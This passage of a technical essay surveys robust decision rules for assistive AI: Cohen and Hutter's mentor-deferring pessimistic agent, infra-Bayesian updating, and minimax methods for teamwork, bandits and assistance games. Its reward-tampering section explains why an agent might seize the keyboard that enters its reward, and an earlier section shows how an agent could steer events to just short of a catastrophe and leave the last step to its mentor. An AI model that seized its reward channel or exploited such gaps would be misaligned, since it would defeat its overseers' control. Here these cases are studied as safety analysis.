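β may have to be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, keeping δ to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start would raise the true model's probability. But this would not raise c_E, because the evidence supports the copy as much as it supports the true model. Even with the true model's probability close to 1, β would have to be about 0.99999.

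No single β covers every event either. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 100,000 doctored copies can have a prior of 0.00001 or more. This limit also lets the agent act usefully, since almost any action is unprecedented in some respect, such as being the first watering on a Tuesday after hail. A high β protects against events whose doctored copies have fairly high prior probability, but the theorem does not guarantee that these are the events people fear.

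### Matching the mentor

The second result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. This also requires the true world-model and the mentor's policy to be among those the agent considers.

Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. The total number of times the agent defers also need not be limited, even if the probability of deferring falls toward zero. If the agent deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would defer about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million, and the expected total would grow without limit. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state, so a machine that has ruined the garden only has to match what the mentor could do with a ruined garden.

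In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so she averages 0.75. The agent improves on this by choosing heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all.

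This result is compatible with the safety theorem, even though the observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, because when β is close to 1 the mentor will probably have made the choice that finally convinces the observer. An agent can therefore bring a situation to one step short of such an event and leave the last step to the mentor. Trusting her to avoid a catastrophe means trusting her in positions she would never have reached by herself. A corollary gives firmer protection against single actions. The agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided the model class can identify such actions.

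An imitation learner could also match a mentor while asking for less and less help. Cohen and Hutter favor their agent because it might do much better than the mentor. They expect an agent with β at 0.99 to use patterns that a person has overlooked, even though her observations make them 99% likely. They present this argument as informal, and the coin is their only proven example.

### Tampering with the reward

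Including the reward in the world-model raises the question of what the reward measures. Suppose a person types in a score after inspecting the garden. One model could treat the reward as whatever number is entered at the keyboard, and another as how satisfied she is. Both models fit everything the machine has seen, because she has always typed a score that reflects her satisfaction.

Taking over the keyboard would earn the machine 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, while honest work would earn it 0.6 under both. A machine that gave the first model a probability of 0.7 and maximised the average would take the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter's agent would keep working if both models were in its set. They say that this reassurance is informal and needs more rigour. Its weak point is that pessimism gives no protection if the agent drops the second model from the set for having too little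 posterior probability.

The agent's behaviour therefore still depends heavily on the prior, which sets the order in which the agent admits models and determines c_E for every event. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as idealised, and it is tractable only for very simple classes of models. A class large enough to make the assumption about the true model harmless includes every world-model that a computer can approximate, and an agent cannot in practice compute a posterior over all of them. If the class is small enough for a machine to run every model in it, the machine needs more computing power than any one of those models, so the class cannot contain an exact model of a world that includes the machine.

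### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for machines whose hypotheses don't include the true world. Theorists call this the non-realizable setting, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes it as the most realistic setting because the world is so computationally complex. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that an ordinary Bayesian is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for one of its hypotheses to describe, and that this certainty is misplaced.

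Her solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For an infinite string of bits, a hypothesis might specify that every second bit is 0 and leave the others open. It then corresponds to the convex set of all probability distributions with those zeros. In the garden, a hypothesis might specify that the owner picks whatever is ripe on Saturdays and leave the rest of her behaviour open.

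The machine has a prior over these hypotheses, but no probabilities within each one. If hypothesis i has prior probability p_i and allows the set of environments H_i, a policy π is worth

V(π) = Σ_i p_i · min over ν in H_i of E[U | π, ν],

where U is the utility function. The machine chooses the policy with the highest V. If every set contains a single environment, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maximin over a credal set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. What Kosoy and Appel add is an account of how such a machine can learn over time.

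When the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the machine may be able to learn this and achieve at least what that set guarantees, even if the environment as a whole is too complicated for any computer to model. But *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the guarantees researchers can currently prove for these agents are "pretty weak", although its author thinks the theory may bring stronger ones closer.

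### How updating can reverse a plan

A machine with a single prior can make a plan, observe something, update and find that the plan still looks best. With a credal set, the plan may no longer look best after the update. Suppose the gardening machine has to plan for a weekend that is equally likely to be wet or dry. It doesn't know whether the owner wants vegetables or wildlife, and it has no probabilities for either. If it is dry, the only job is watering, which is worth 10 to an owner who wants vegetables and 2 to one who wants wildlife. If it is wet, the machine can either weed the beds, which is worth 10 to the vegetable owner and 1 to the wildlife owner, or dig a pond, which is worth 0 and 8 respectively.

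| Plan for wet weather | Expected value, vegetables | Expected value, wildlife | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed the beds | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dig a pond | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The machine therefore plans to dig a pond if it rains, and then it rains. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set. Rain was equally likely under both, so the machine still can't tell which owner it has. Weeding is now worth at least 1 and digging at least 0, so it abandons its plan and weeds, even though the rain provided no evidence about what she wants. Always doing this cuts its original guarantee from 5 to 1.5.

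The pond was attractive because a dry weekend would have served an owner who wants vegetables much better than one who wants wildlife, and digging in wet weather balanced this out. The update dropped the dry weekend from the calculation. A Bayesian with one prior doesn't have this problem, because the dry weekend adds the same amount to the expected value of both plans.

Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps two extra numbers for each distribution: the probability the distribution gave to what has happened, and the expected utility it assigned to the branches that didn't happen. After the rain, the first number is 0.5 for both owners, and the second is 5 for vegetables and 1 for wildlife. Weeding then scores 5 + 0.5 · 10 = 10 for vegetables and 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5 for wildlife. Digging scores 5 + 0 = 5 for vegetables and 1 + 0.5 · 8 = 5 for wildlife. These scores match those in the original plan,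 so the machine digs the pond.

Both numbers are necessary. Suppose one distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.01, and an action is worth 10 under both. Scaling by these probabilities alone gives 5 and 0.1, so the machine would plan for the second distribution, even though the evidence counts against it. The constant corrects this by adding back the utility expected under the second distribution from cases where the observation does not occur.

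Minimax regret can also make the machine reverse a plan. Suppose that in either weather it must choose between the beds and the pond and cannot randomise. Working on the beds has a regret of 8 if the owner wants wildlife, and working on the pond has a regret of 10 if she wants vegetables. Before it sees the weather, the machine plans to do one job if it is wet and the other if it is dry, which gives a largest expected regret of 5. Once it sees the weather, it chooses the beds either way, which raises the largest expected regret to 8. Cohen and Hutter's agent updates each model separately and replans at every step, so it can also drop a plan for this reason, though their theorems still apply to it.

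It is debatable whether a machine should stick to its plan. If the weekend is wet, an owner who wants vegetables gets nothing, and the plan was justified by a benefit that only a dry weekend would have brought. One argument for consistency is that designers state their guarantees from the start, and a machine that keeps changing its plan can't deliver them. That argument is weaker if the machine later learns that its original set of possibilities was badly chosen, because its plan would then be based on a mistake.

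### Hypotheses under which nothing matters

Some hypotheses allow such terrible environments that every action has the same worst case. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that hail will destroy the garden whatever it does. This adds 0.05 · 0 to the value of every policy, so the machine chooses as it would without that hypothesis. The same is true of a hypothesis that a miracle will make the garden perfect whatever the machine does, because only differences between actions affect the choice.

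This works because the hail is a separate hypothesis with its own probability. If the machine put hail and ordinary weather in the same set, every policy would have a worst case of 0 and the machine would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The difference is clearer if one action still helps. Picking the vegetables before they are ripe is worth 2 in any weather, while waiting is worth 10 normally and 0 if it hails. If both possibilities are in one set, the machine picks the vegetables early. If they are separate hypotheses, with probability 0.95 for normal weather and 0.05 for hail, waiting has an expected value of 9.5, so the machine waits. Infra-Bayesianism can therefore avoid the paralysis of plain maximin, but only if somebody can estimate the probability of hail. The designer has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which go inside the sets.

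### The first small tests

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first working implementation of the theory for learning agents. The implementation covers only problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the situation. In the first test, the researchers gave the agent a single distribution, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four environments.

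The next test had two slot machines, or arms. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process set both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of 0.4. Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities sometimes chose the first arm and could lose more. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, as the paper acknowledges. The infra-Bayesian agent would have kept choosing the second arm even if the first had paid better every time.

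A third test used Newcomb's problem, where someone predicts the agent's choice in advance. One box always held $1, and the other held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Taking only the second box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. The researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn anything. Problems like this matter for assistance because a person may also choose her actions by predicting how the machine will respond, as in the paperclip example.

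The most informative test had a trap. One arm paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probabilities for whether its world was safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents did. The results for agents that always took the action that looked best were:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
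|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. But its median regret in the mostly safe worlds was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. It almost always chose the worse arm, which gave it no evidence about whether the other arm was dangerous. A mentor who tried the better arm could have supplied that evidence.

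The prior in the third row also had to be badly wrong to cause this much damage. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm added 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, whereas avoiding it in a safe world added 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave more reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm once the probability of a risky world exceeded 4%. A designer with no idea of the true probability could have protected the agent by choosing a prior of 10%.

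The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* provides some theory for longer problems, with a planning algorithm for a fixed number of steps that uses credal sets in place of exact transition probabilities. None of the 2026 tests involved a person whose preferences the agent had to learn.

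### Letting the worst case range over what people want

People studying the theory have asked whether the worst case can also range over a person's unknown utility function. Formally it can, if the designer treats the preference parameter θ as a hidden part of the environment and lets U depend on both θ and what happens, as in the wet weekend example. U has to be fixed in this way because the update rule uses it to calculate the utility of the branches that didn't happen.

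The machine's behavior then depends on how the designer groups the candidates. If all values of θ are in one set, the machine uses plain maximin over utility functions and needs a common zero and a common scale, as in the 2015 proposal. If each value is a separate hypothesis, the machine averages over preferences with a prior and is pessimistic only about the rest of the world. Intermediate arrangements group similar preferences into sets and give each set a probability. Infra-Bayesianism allows all of these arrangements but doesn't determine which is right.

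One reply to the question was that a machine that plans for the worst might need a utility function that looks strange to people in order to behave well. Suppose the owner would happily take a gamble worth 10 in one case and −5 in the other. A machine that knows her utility function but has no probabilities for the two cases will refuse it. To make the machine act as she wants, the designer would have to record the bad outcome as better than doing nothing, which is false. She would then have trouble checking what the machine had learned about her. She could check an accurate record, but it would make the machine more cautious than she is.

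Another objection is that worst-case planning is too pessimistic about ordinary ignorance. When people don't understand part of a system, they usually expect some disorder, with good luck as well as bad. A machine that plans for the worst may instead treat its ignorance as if it led to states worse than disorder, which a random disturbance would probably improve. For example, guessing at random on a quiz with five options per question gets 20% right on average, so a much lower score on a long quiz takes systematic error. The defence is that some hypotheses limit the worst case, such as the hypothesis that the quiz answers are unrelated to the machine's guesses. This helps only if the designer includes such hypotheses and gives them enough weight.

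Another question is whether the machine would try to learn what people want, or would assume that learning would leave the worst case just as bad. In the choice between vegetables and wildflowers, a maximin machine had no reason to ask the owner which they preferred, because the owner might value the two equally, in which case answering would not benefit them.

The reason to ask returns if the designer makes that indifferent owner a separate hypothesis with probability q, and fills the other set with owners who care about only one of the two. Tossing a coin is then worth 0.5, and asking a question that costs her c is worth

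(1 − q)(1 − c) + q(0.5 − c) = 1 − q/2 − c,

so the machine asks whenever c is below (1 − q)/2. At q = 0.2, it would accept a cost of up to 0.4. This calculation takes for granted that she answers truthfully in every environment the machine considers. If one set also contains owners whose answers bear no relation to what they want, her answer again can't raise that set's guarantee.

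## Robustness to how the human behaves

When the garden machine asks its owner whether she wants vegetables or wildflowers, it needs a model of how her preferences produce what she says and does. Without one, it can't interpret her answer, even if it has a complete list of the things she might want. If the model is wrong, the machine can misread her, as the tidying machine misread the owner of the papers on the desk.

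Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a mistake that assistive robots make when they learn from demonstrations. People with physical disabilities often can't demonstrate the movement they want. Robots usually assume that every user could have given any demonstration, so they copy what the user did, even if it isn't what she meant. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead compares her demonstration only with similar or simpler ones.

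A designer could also make the machine plan for a range of human behaviour, as well as a range of preferences. Suppose the owner cares about only one of the two plantings and answers correctly with probability r. Planting what she asks for is then worth r to her on average, while the mixed planting is worth 0.8 whichever she prefers. If the machine assumes that r is at least 0.95, it follows her answer. If the designer widens the range to include 0.7, a maximin machine plants the mixture whatever she says. An owner who answers correctly 70% of the time then gets 0.8 instead of an average of 0.7, but one who answers correctly 95% of the time loses 0.15 on average because the machine discards good evidence.

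### Guarantees against opponents and with partners

In a competitive game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a minimax policy guarantees a minimum value against any opponent because it already allows for the opponent's best play. Programs can approach such a policy through self-play, by training against copies of themselves.

Self-play has no such guarantee in a cooperative game. Suppose two players must each say "Heads" or "Tails" at the same time, and both score 1 if they say the same word and 0 if they don't. Two copies of a program might learn to say Heads and score 1 every time. If one of them is paired with a partner who always says Tails, it scores 0, even though both players have the same goal.

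An assistant that knows its partner's convention scores 1. If it must suit both conventions and can't tell them apart, it can guarantee at most an expected score of 0.5, by tossing a coin to choose the word. Always using the same word guarantees only 0. Minimax regret also selects the coin toss, since the best possible score is 1 under either convention. The guarantee falls as conventions are added, and with ten possible words it would be only 0.1.

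Some knowledge of the population helps. If between 70% and 95% of partners say Heads, the assistant can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.7 by saying Heads. It could also learn a partner's convention over many rounds, but it would still have to guess in the first round.

Osa and Harada (2024), in *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, note that a robot caregiver trained with one simulated care-receiver may fail with another. They propose training the robot with varied care-receiver behaviours, some of them chosen adversarially.

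### Training with the worst mix of partners

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies a worst-case rule to the choice of training partners. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Developers often train such an agent with a set of partners that each appear equally often. This prepares the agent for that mix of partners, but the mix it meets in actual use may be different.

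Villin and colleagues therefore look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over β of Σ_σ β(σ) · U(π, σ).

Here σ is a scenario, which specifies the partners and the number of copies of the agent, U is the agent's expected utility in that scenario, and β is a prior over scenarios. The worst β is a least favourable prior, here over partners, so with a finite training set no other mix of partners gives the best policy a lower expected utility.

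A second version minimises the largest regret. This helps when a partner makes success impossible, for example by blocking the kitchen door. An adversary that minimises utility could choose this partner every time, and the agent would learn nothing. Every policy has zero regret with this partner, so an adversary that maximises regret would gain nothing by choosing him. The drawback is that calculating regret requires computing the best policy for every scenario.

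Both versions use an algorithm called gradient descent-ascent:

1. Start with a random policy and give every scenario the same weight.
2. Measure the policy's utility or regret in each scenario.
3. Move weight towards the scenarios with low utility or high regret.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more under the weights used in this round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then pick one of the resulting policies at random.

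Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners who resemble those used in training. Suppose that, in every situation, a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by a total of less than ε. The worst-case utility then falls by less than ε · T² · r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward. The corresponding bound for regret is twice as large.

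They first tested the method on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. The researchers trained the agent with nine simple strategies, then tested it with 512 random variations on them, with ε set to 0.5. The test results are more informative than the theorem, whose guarantee is no use here because it allows a loss of 11.25 from a worst-case utility of 3, and no score can be below 0.

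The second test was a cooking game in which two players deliver tomato soup, and both earn 20 for each delivery. The training partners were ten programs that differed in how much they cared about each other's rewards and how strongly they avoided penalties. The researchers produced ten test partners in the same way, using a different random seed. The results with unfamiliar partners were:

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst | Cooking: largest regret |
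|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin agent secured 3 by defecting, which is the best reply to a partner who always defects. But two copies of it that defect throughout earn 3 each instead of 12, a regret of 9. The agent also hadn't learned how to respond to cooperative partners, because the worst-case prior excluded them from training. Villin and colleagues think another policy could keep the same guarantee and do better with other partners.

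In the cooking game, both worst-case methods did better than equal weights on all three measures. Part of this advantage may come from faster learning, since maximin also had a higher average score than equal weights with the training partners, which training with equal weights should maximise. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights work like a curriculum. The maximin agent's worst score fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with new ones, or from about eleven soups to three. With a separate set of benchmark partners, its worst score was again 225, so the size of the drop depends heavily on who the new partners are.

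All the partners were programs, and the agent always knew the task. In an assistance game, each scenario would have to combine a preference with a way of acting on it, so ten preferences and ten kinds of behaviour would make a hundred scenarios. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues) instead studies policies that adapt to a new user's type after deployment. Adapting could recover some of the performance a fixed policy gives up, if the user's behaviour reveals her type.

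### Limiting the adversary with past behaviour

A designer can also use data on how people have behaved to restrict the worst case, without listing every kind of partner. *A Minimax Robust Approach for Learning to Assist Users with Pointing Tasks* (Behpour and Ziebart, 2015) does this for people whose motor impairments make it hard to use a cursor. The user has to reach one of several targets on a screen. The program can help once, by choosing where the cursor starts, but it can't observe which target she wants.

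The program picks the starting position to keep the expected completion time short. An adversary picks the distribution of completion times for each layout, target and starting position, and tries to make the expected time long. So that it can't make every movement endlessly slow, it must reproduce certain averages from earlier trials. In Behpour and Ziebart's example, these are the averages of y, y² and

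y · log(distance/size + 1),

where y is the completion time, distance is how far the cursor starts from the target, and size is the target's diameter. The last average reflects Fitts's law, an established rule that people take longer to reach targets that are small or far away.

The estimate is the time predicted by Fitts's law, plus a penalty at the position the program favours. The penalty is larger if earlier trials seldom used that position. For the same layout and target probabilities, a position used in 2% of trials gets five times the penalty of one used in 10%. Scaling the penalty this way is useful because the program's earlier choices determined which positions it has data on.

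The program here keeps a prior over the targets the user might want and plans for the worst case only in how she pursues them. The maximin methods for learning from demonstrations instead took the worst case over rewards and made a fixed assumption about the expert's competence.

Behpour and Ziebart's two-page workshop paper illustrates the method with a map of expected completion times on a sample screen, and shows that a local search can settle on a position that isn't the best. The paper reports no trials of whether the program helped anyone point faster, so the case for it is still theoretical.

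### A person who is still learning what she wants

The models of behaviour so far assume that the person knows her own preferences. Hadfield-Menell drops this assumption in his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In one example, a woman has either coffee or tea each morning. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and making a drink herself lowers her payoff by 0.1. A robot can make a drink before she wakes up or let her make her own.

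If she knows which drink she prefers, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make the same from then on. If she doesn't know, her first choice is random and this policy makes it permanent, so she gets only 0.5 a day on average, compared with about 0.9 without the robot. The robot should instead make her a drink on the first day so that she finds out whether she likes it, let her choose on the second, and copy that choice afterwards. She then gets 1 a day from the third day on.

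*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies the general problem. In each round the human suggests one of several arms, the robot pulls that arm or another, and only the human sees the reward. The paper proves that if the human is greedy, always suggesting the arm that looks best so far, a robot that pulls her most frequent suggestion can get stuck on a worse arm forever. After a few unlucky results she stops suggesting the better arm, and the robot, by pulling her most frequent suggestion, keeps her from trying it again.

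A robot can avoid this without knowing exactly how she learns. It keeps trying every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the one she has suggested most. As long as she suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other arm, the average regret per round falls to zero. This guarantee covers a broad class of human behaviour, but convergence may take arbitrarily long.

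Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help particular kinds of simulated human, then paired them with other kinds. The figures below show how much reward three of these robots added over 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit.

| How the human behaves | Robot expects a mostly greedy learner | Robot expects win-stay-lose-shift | Robot expects an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy: usually suggests the best arm so far | 2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
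| Win-stay-lose-shift: changes arm after every failure | 0.94 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: suggests arms in proportion to their chance of being best | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours arms that might prove good, with some noise | 1.76 | −1.19 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index: learns almost optimally | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |
| Expert: knows the best arm but sometimes slips | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.46 |

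Assuming that the human was an expert made things worse for four of the five learners. Chan and colleagues do not apply the rules discussed earlier to these figures, but it can be done. A robot that passes on every suggestion unchanged adds 0 for every learner. A designer using maximin would choose this robot, because all six trained robots harmed the Gittins learner, who hardly needed help. A designer using minimax regret without randomising would choose the robot trained for a mostly greedy learner, whose largest regret is 2.81, compared with 3.75 for passing suggestions on unchanged. If the Gittins learner could be ruled out, that robot would add at least 0.24 for every remaining learner, so a designer using maximin would also choose a robot that helps.

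These choices depend on six invented people. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the first author considers the warning about ignoring human learning the main result, but thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He also says that human data would have made the paper much stronger, and that it is far from obvious how to build learning into practical algorithms.

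### What her choices can still tell the robot

The person who learns best alone is not always the easiest to help. Someone who uses win-stay-lose-shift never settles on the best arm, because she leaves it after every failure. But when rewards are either 0 or 1, a robot that knows her strategy can infer each reward exactly from her next suggestion, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robot and this person together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

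In general, a robot can't choose well unless her actions carry enough information. If there are N equally likely best arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, her actions must contain at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about the best arm. For a 10% error rate, this is 0.8 bits with four arms and 2.6 with sixteen. Across 12 simulated strategies, those that conveyed more information in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

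However, the robot has to interpret the human's suggestions correctly. If she reverses win-stay-lose-shift, changing arm after every success and staying after every failure, her suggestions are just as informative, but a robot that expects win-stay-lose-shift treats every success as a failure. Hadfield-Menell warns that such a pair may even minimise her utility.

A robot that must tolerate both codes faces the Heads-or-Tails problem again, and here more rounds don't help. Suppose the first arm pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and she uses win-stay-lose-shift. After the robot pulls the first arm, she repeats it 80% of the time; after it pulls the second, she repeats that one 20% of the time. If the payout rates are swapped and she uses the reverse code, she behaves the same way. Because the robot never sees the rewards, it can't distinguish the two cases however long it watches.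 If it knew her code, it could average close to 0.8 per round, but the most it can guarantee under both codes is 0.5.

One way to help the robot tell the human's codes apart is to let her choices affect the world directly. If she and the robot take turns pulling arms, using the reverse code means leaving an arm just after it produces a reward. She loses reward by doing this, so the robot has reason to rule that code out. Win-stay-lose-shift also becomes less attractive, because she now loses reward when she leaves a good arm after one failure. She has less freedom to signal, but the robot has fewer codes to distinguish.

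Hadfield-Menell found a similar benefit in simulations of the kitchen game, where the human's moves must both help make the meal and reveal the recipe. When she chose moves that taught the robot what she wanted, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over robots trained with different models of her, even when she made errors. When she acted as if she were cooking alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

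## Repeated assistance games with no distribution over preferences

In the assistive bandit, the robot never saw the rewards, so it could watch a person indefinitely without learning which of two opposite codes she was using. An assistant that sees the rewards can learn by trial and error what her signals mean, and may not need a prior over what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a game that a human and an assistant play many times. The human's preference can change in every round, and the guarantee holds for every sequence of preferences that doesn't depend on how the two have played.

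### Regret against the best code in hindsight

The game has N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions. Before play begins, an imaginary player called nature fixes a preference for each of T rounds. Each round then has three steps:

1. The human observes her preference θ and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both see the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on θ and the two actions.

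The assistant learns only the reward for the response it chose. The human knows θ, so she can also work out the reward any other pair of actions would have produced. Unlike the original assistance game, where θ is fixed and the state of the world changes, this game has a changing θ and no state, so nothing the assistant does in one round affects the next.

Suppose the owner of a garden wants a machine to do one job each day: watering, weeding or pruning. She signals which one by leaving either a watering can or a rake by the door. The reward is 1 if the machine does the job she wants and 0 otherwise. Over 100 days she wants watering 50 times, weeding 30 times and pruning 20 times. With two signals for three jobs, the best fixed arrangement is for the can to mean watering and the rake to mean weeding, which earns a total reward of 80.

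Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance against this kind of arrangement. A joint policy consists of a human policy π_H, which gives an action for each preference, and an assistant policy π_A, which gives a response to each human action. The α-assistance regret is

α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_H^t, π_A^t; θ_t),

where π_H^t and π_A^t are the policies the two use in round t. At α = 1, this is the gap between what they earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If they earned 70 in the garden, their regret is 10. Unlike regret in a single decision problem, assistance regret is a running total, and its benchmark is a fixed code that may itself fail on some days, as it does here whenever she wants pruning.

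The main theorems set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and show that this regret grows more slowly than T. In the long run, the pair therefore earns, on average, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. In the garden, 63% of 80 is 50.6, barely more than the 50 the machine would earn by watering every day and ignoring the tools. In general, repeating some single pair of actions every round earns at least 1/M_H of the best total. That is at least half with two signals but only a tenth with ten, so the 63% guarantee is more useful when the human has many signals.

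### How the pair learns

The human's algorithm begins by planning as if she controlled both players. There are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) joint policies, which is about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions each. But once she fixes the assistant's policy, her own best policy is to take the action with the best result for each preference. She therefore only needs to search over assistant policies, each of which is a table with one response per human action. There are 3,125 such tables when each player has five actions, but 95 trillion when the human has 20 actions and the assistant has five.

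Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking every table by treating a table as a set of pairs, each with a human action and a response. The value of a set under a given preference is the reward of its best pair, because the human will choose that one. Adding a pair never lowers this value, and it adds less when the set already contains a good pair. For example, a pair worth 0.6 adds 0.6 to an empty set but only 0.1 to a set whose best pair is worth 0.5. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity, and the total value over many rounds is also submodular.

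Researchers already had methods for maximising such functions. In *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023), the planner first gives each pair a fractional weight, which turns the search into a smoother problem that standard algorithms can solve, and then rounds the weights at random to get an actual table.

The figure of 63% comes from this rounding. Suppose each of n human actions has one response that would satisfy today's preference, and each of these pairs has a weight of 1/n. The weights add up to 1, so the smoother problem counts the preference as fully satisfied. But if the planner draws each response independently, the chance that the table contains at least one of the right pairs is

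1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

This is 75% for two actions and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as the number of actions grows. The rounding method used here does at least as well as independent draws.

The human now has a plan for both players, but the assistant doesn't know its half and has to learn it from the rewards while she plays hers. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, so one learns what the assistant should do when it sees the can and another learns what it should do when it sees the rake. These algorithms have to adapt when her policy changes. A standard choice, Fixed-Share, returns a little weight to every response after each update, so that a response that did badly under her old policy can recover quickly.

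Every change in her plan makes some of what the assistant has learned out of date, so she should change it rarely. Her algorithm usually keeps its current weights and occasionally draws new ones. It also reuses the same random numbers every time it rounds, because new ones could change the table even when the weights stay the same. The number of changes then grows roughly with √T.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the sum of the regret of her plan, what the assistant loses while tracking her changes, and a small allowance for the chance that she changes more often than expected. This holds for any planning algorithm, so if there are few enough tables to compare directly, she could use one that aims for the full hindsight total instead of 63% of it.

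### Two rates

An assistant that must track p changes has regret that grows with √(pT). Since p grows roughly with √T, the regret grows with T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Any assistant algorithm with the best possible tracking rate achieves this. The assistant needs to know only its own actions, her actions and the rewards, so it doesn't need a list of her possible preferences or a model of how rational she is.

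If the two agree on a code beforehand, she can use her actions to tell the assistant about each change. She plays a start signal, a random string that both of them know, and then spells out the new table. The assistant follows that table until the next start signal. With two tools, three jobs and a million rounds, the start signal takes 40 actions and the table another 4. The pair may earn nothing in those 44 rounds, but the assistant no longer has to relearn the table by trial and error.

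The pair must draw the start signal, a random string, after nature has fixed the preferences. If they drew it earlier, nature could choose preferences that made the human produce it by accident in ordinary play. When they draw it afterwards, the chance that she produces it by accident at any point in a million rounds is at most one in a million.

| | No agreed code | Agreed code |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 63% regret, ignoring logarithms | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
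| How the assistant learns a new table | Trial and error, using the rewards | The human spells it out |
| What the two share before play | Nothing | A code for tables and a random start signal |
| Rounds needed to cut average regret to a tenth | 10,000 times as many | 100 times as many |

Both rates hold under the assumptions that the human follows her algorithm exactly and that play does not influence her preferences. It is an open question whether a human and robot without an agreed code can reach the faster rate.

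These bounds are of little use for short interactions. With two human actions, three responses and every unstated constant set to 1, the general bound guarantees nothing until the pair has played more than a billion rounds. The bound with an agreed code guarantees nothing until the pair has played nearly four million. The pair may do much better in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

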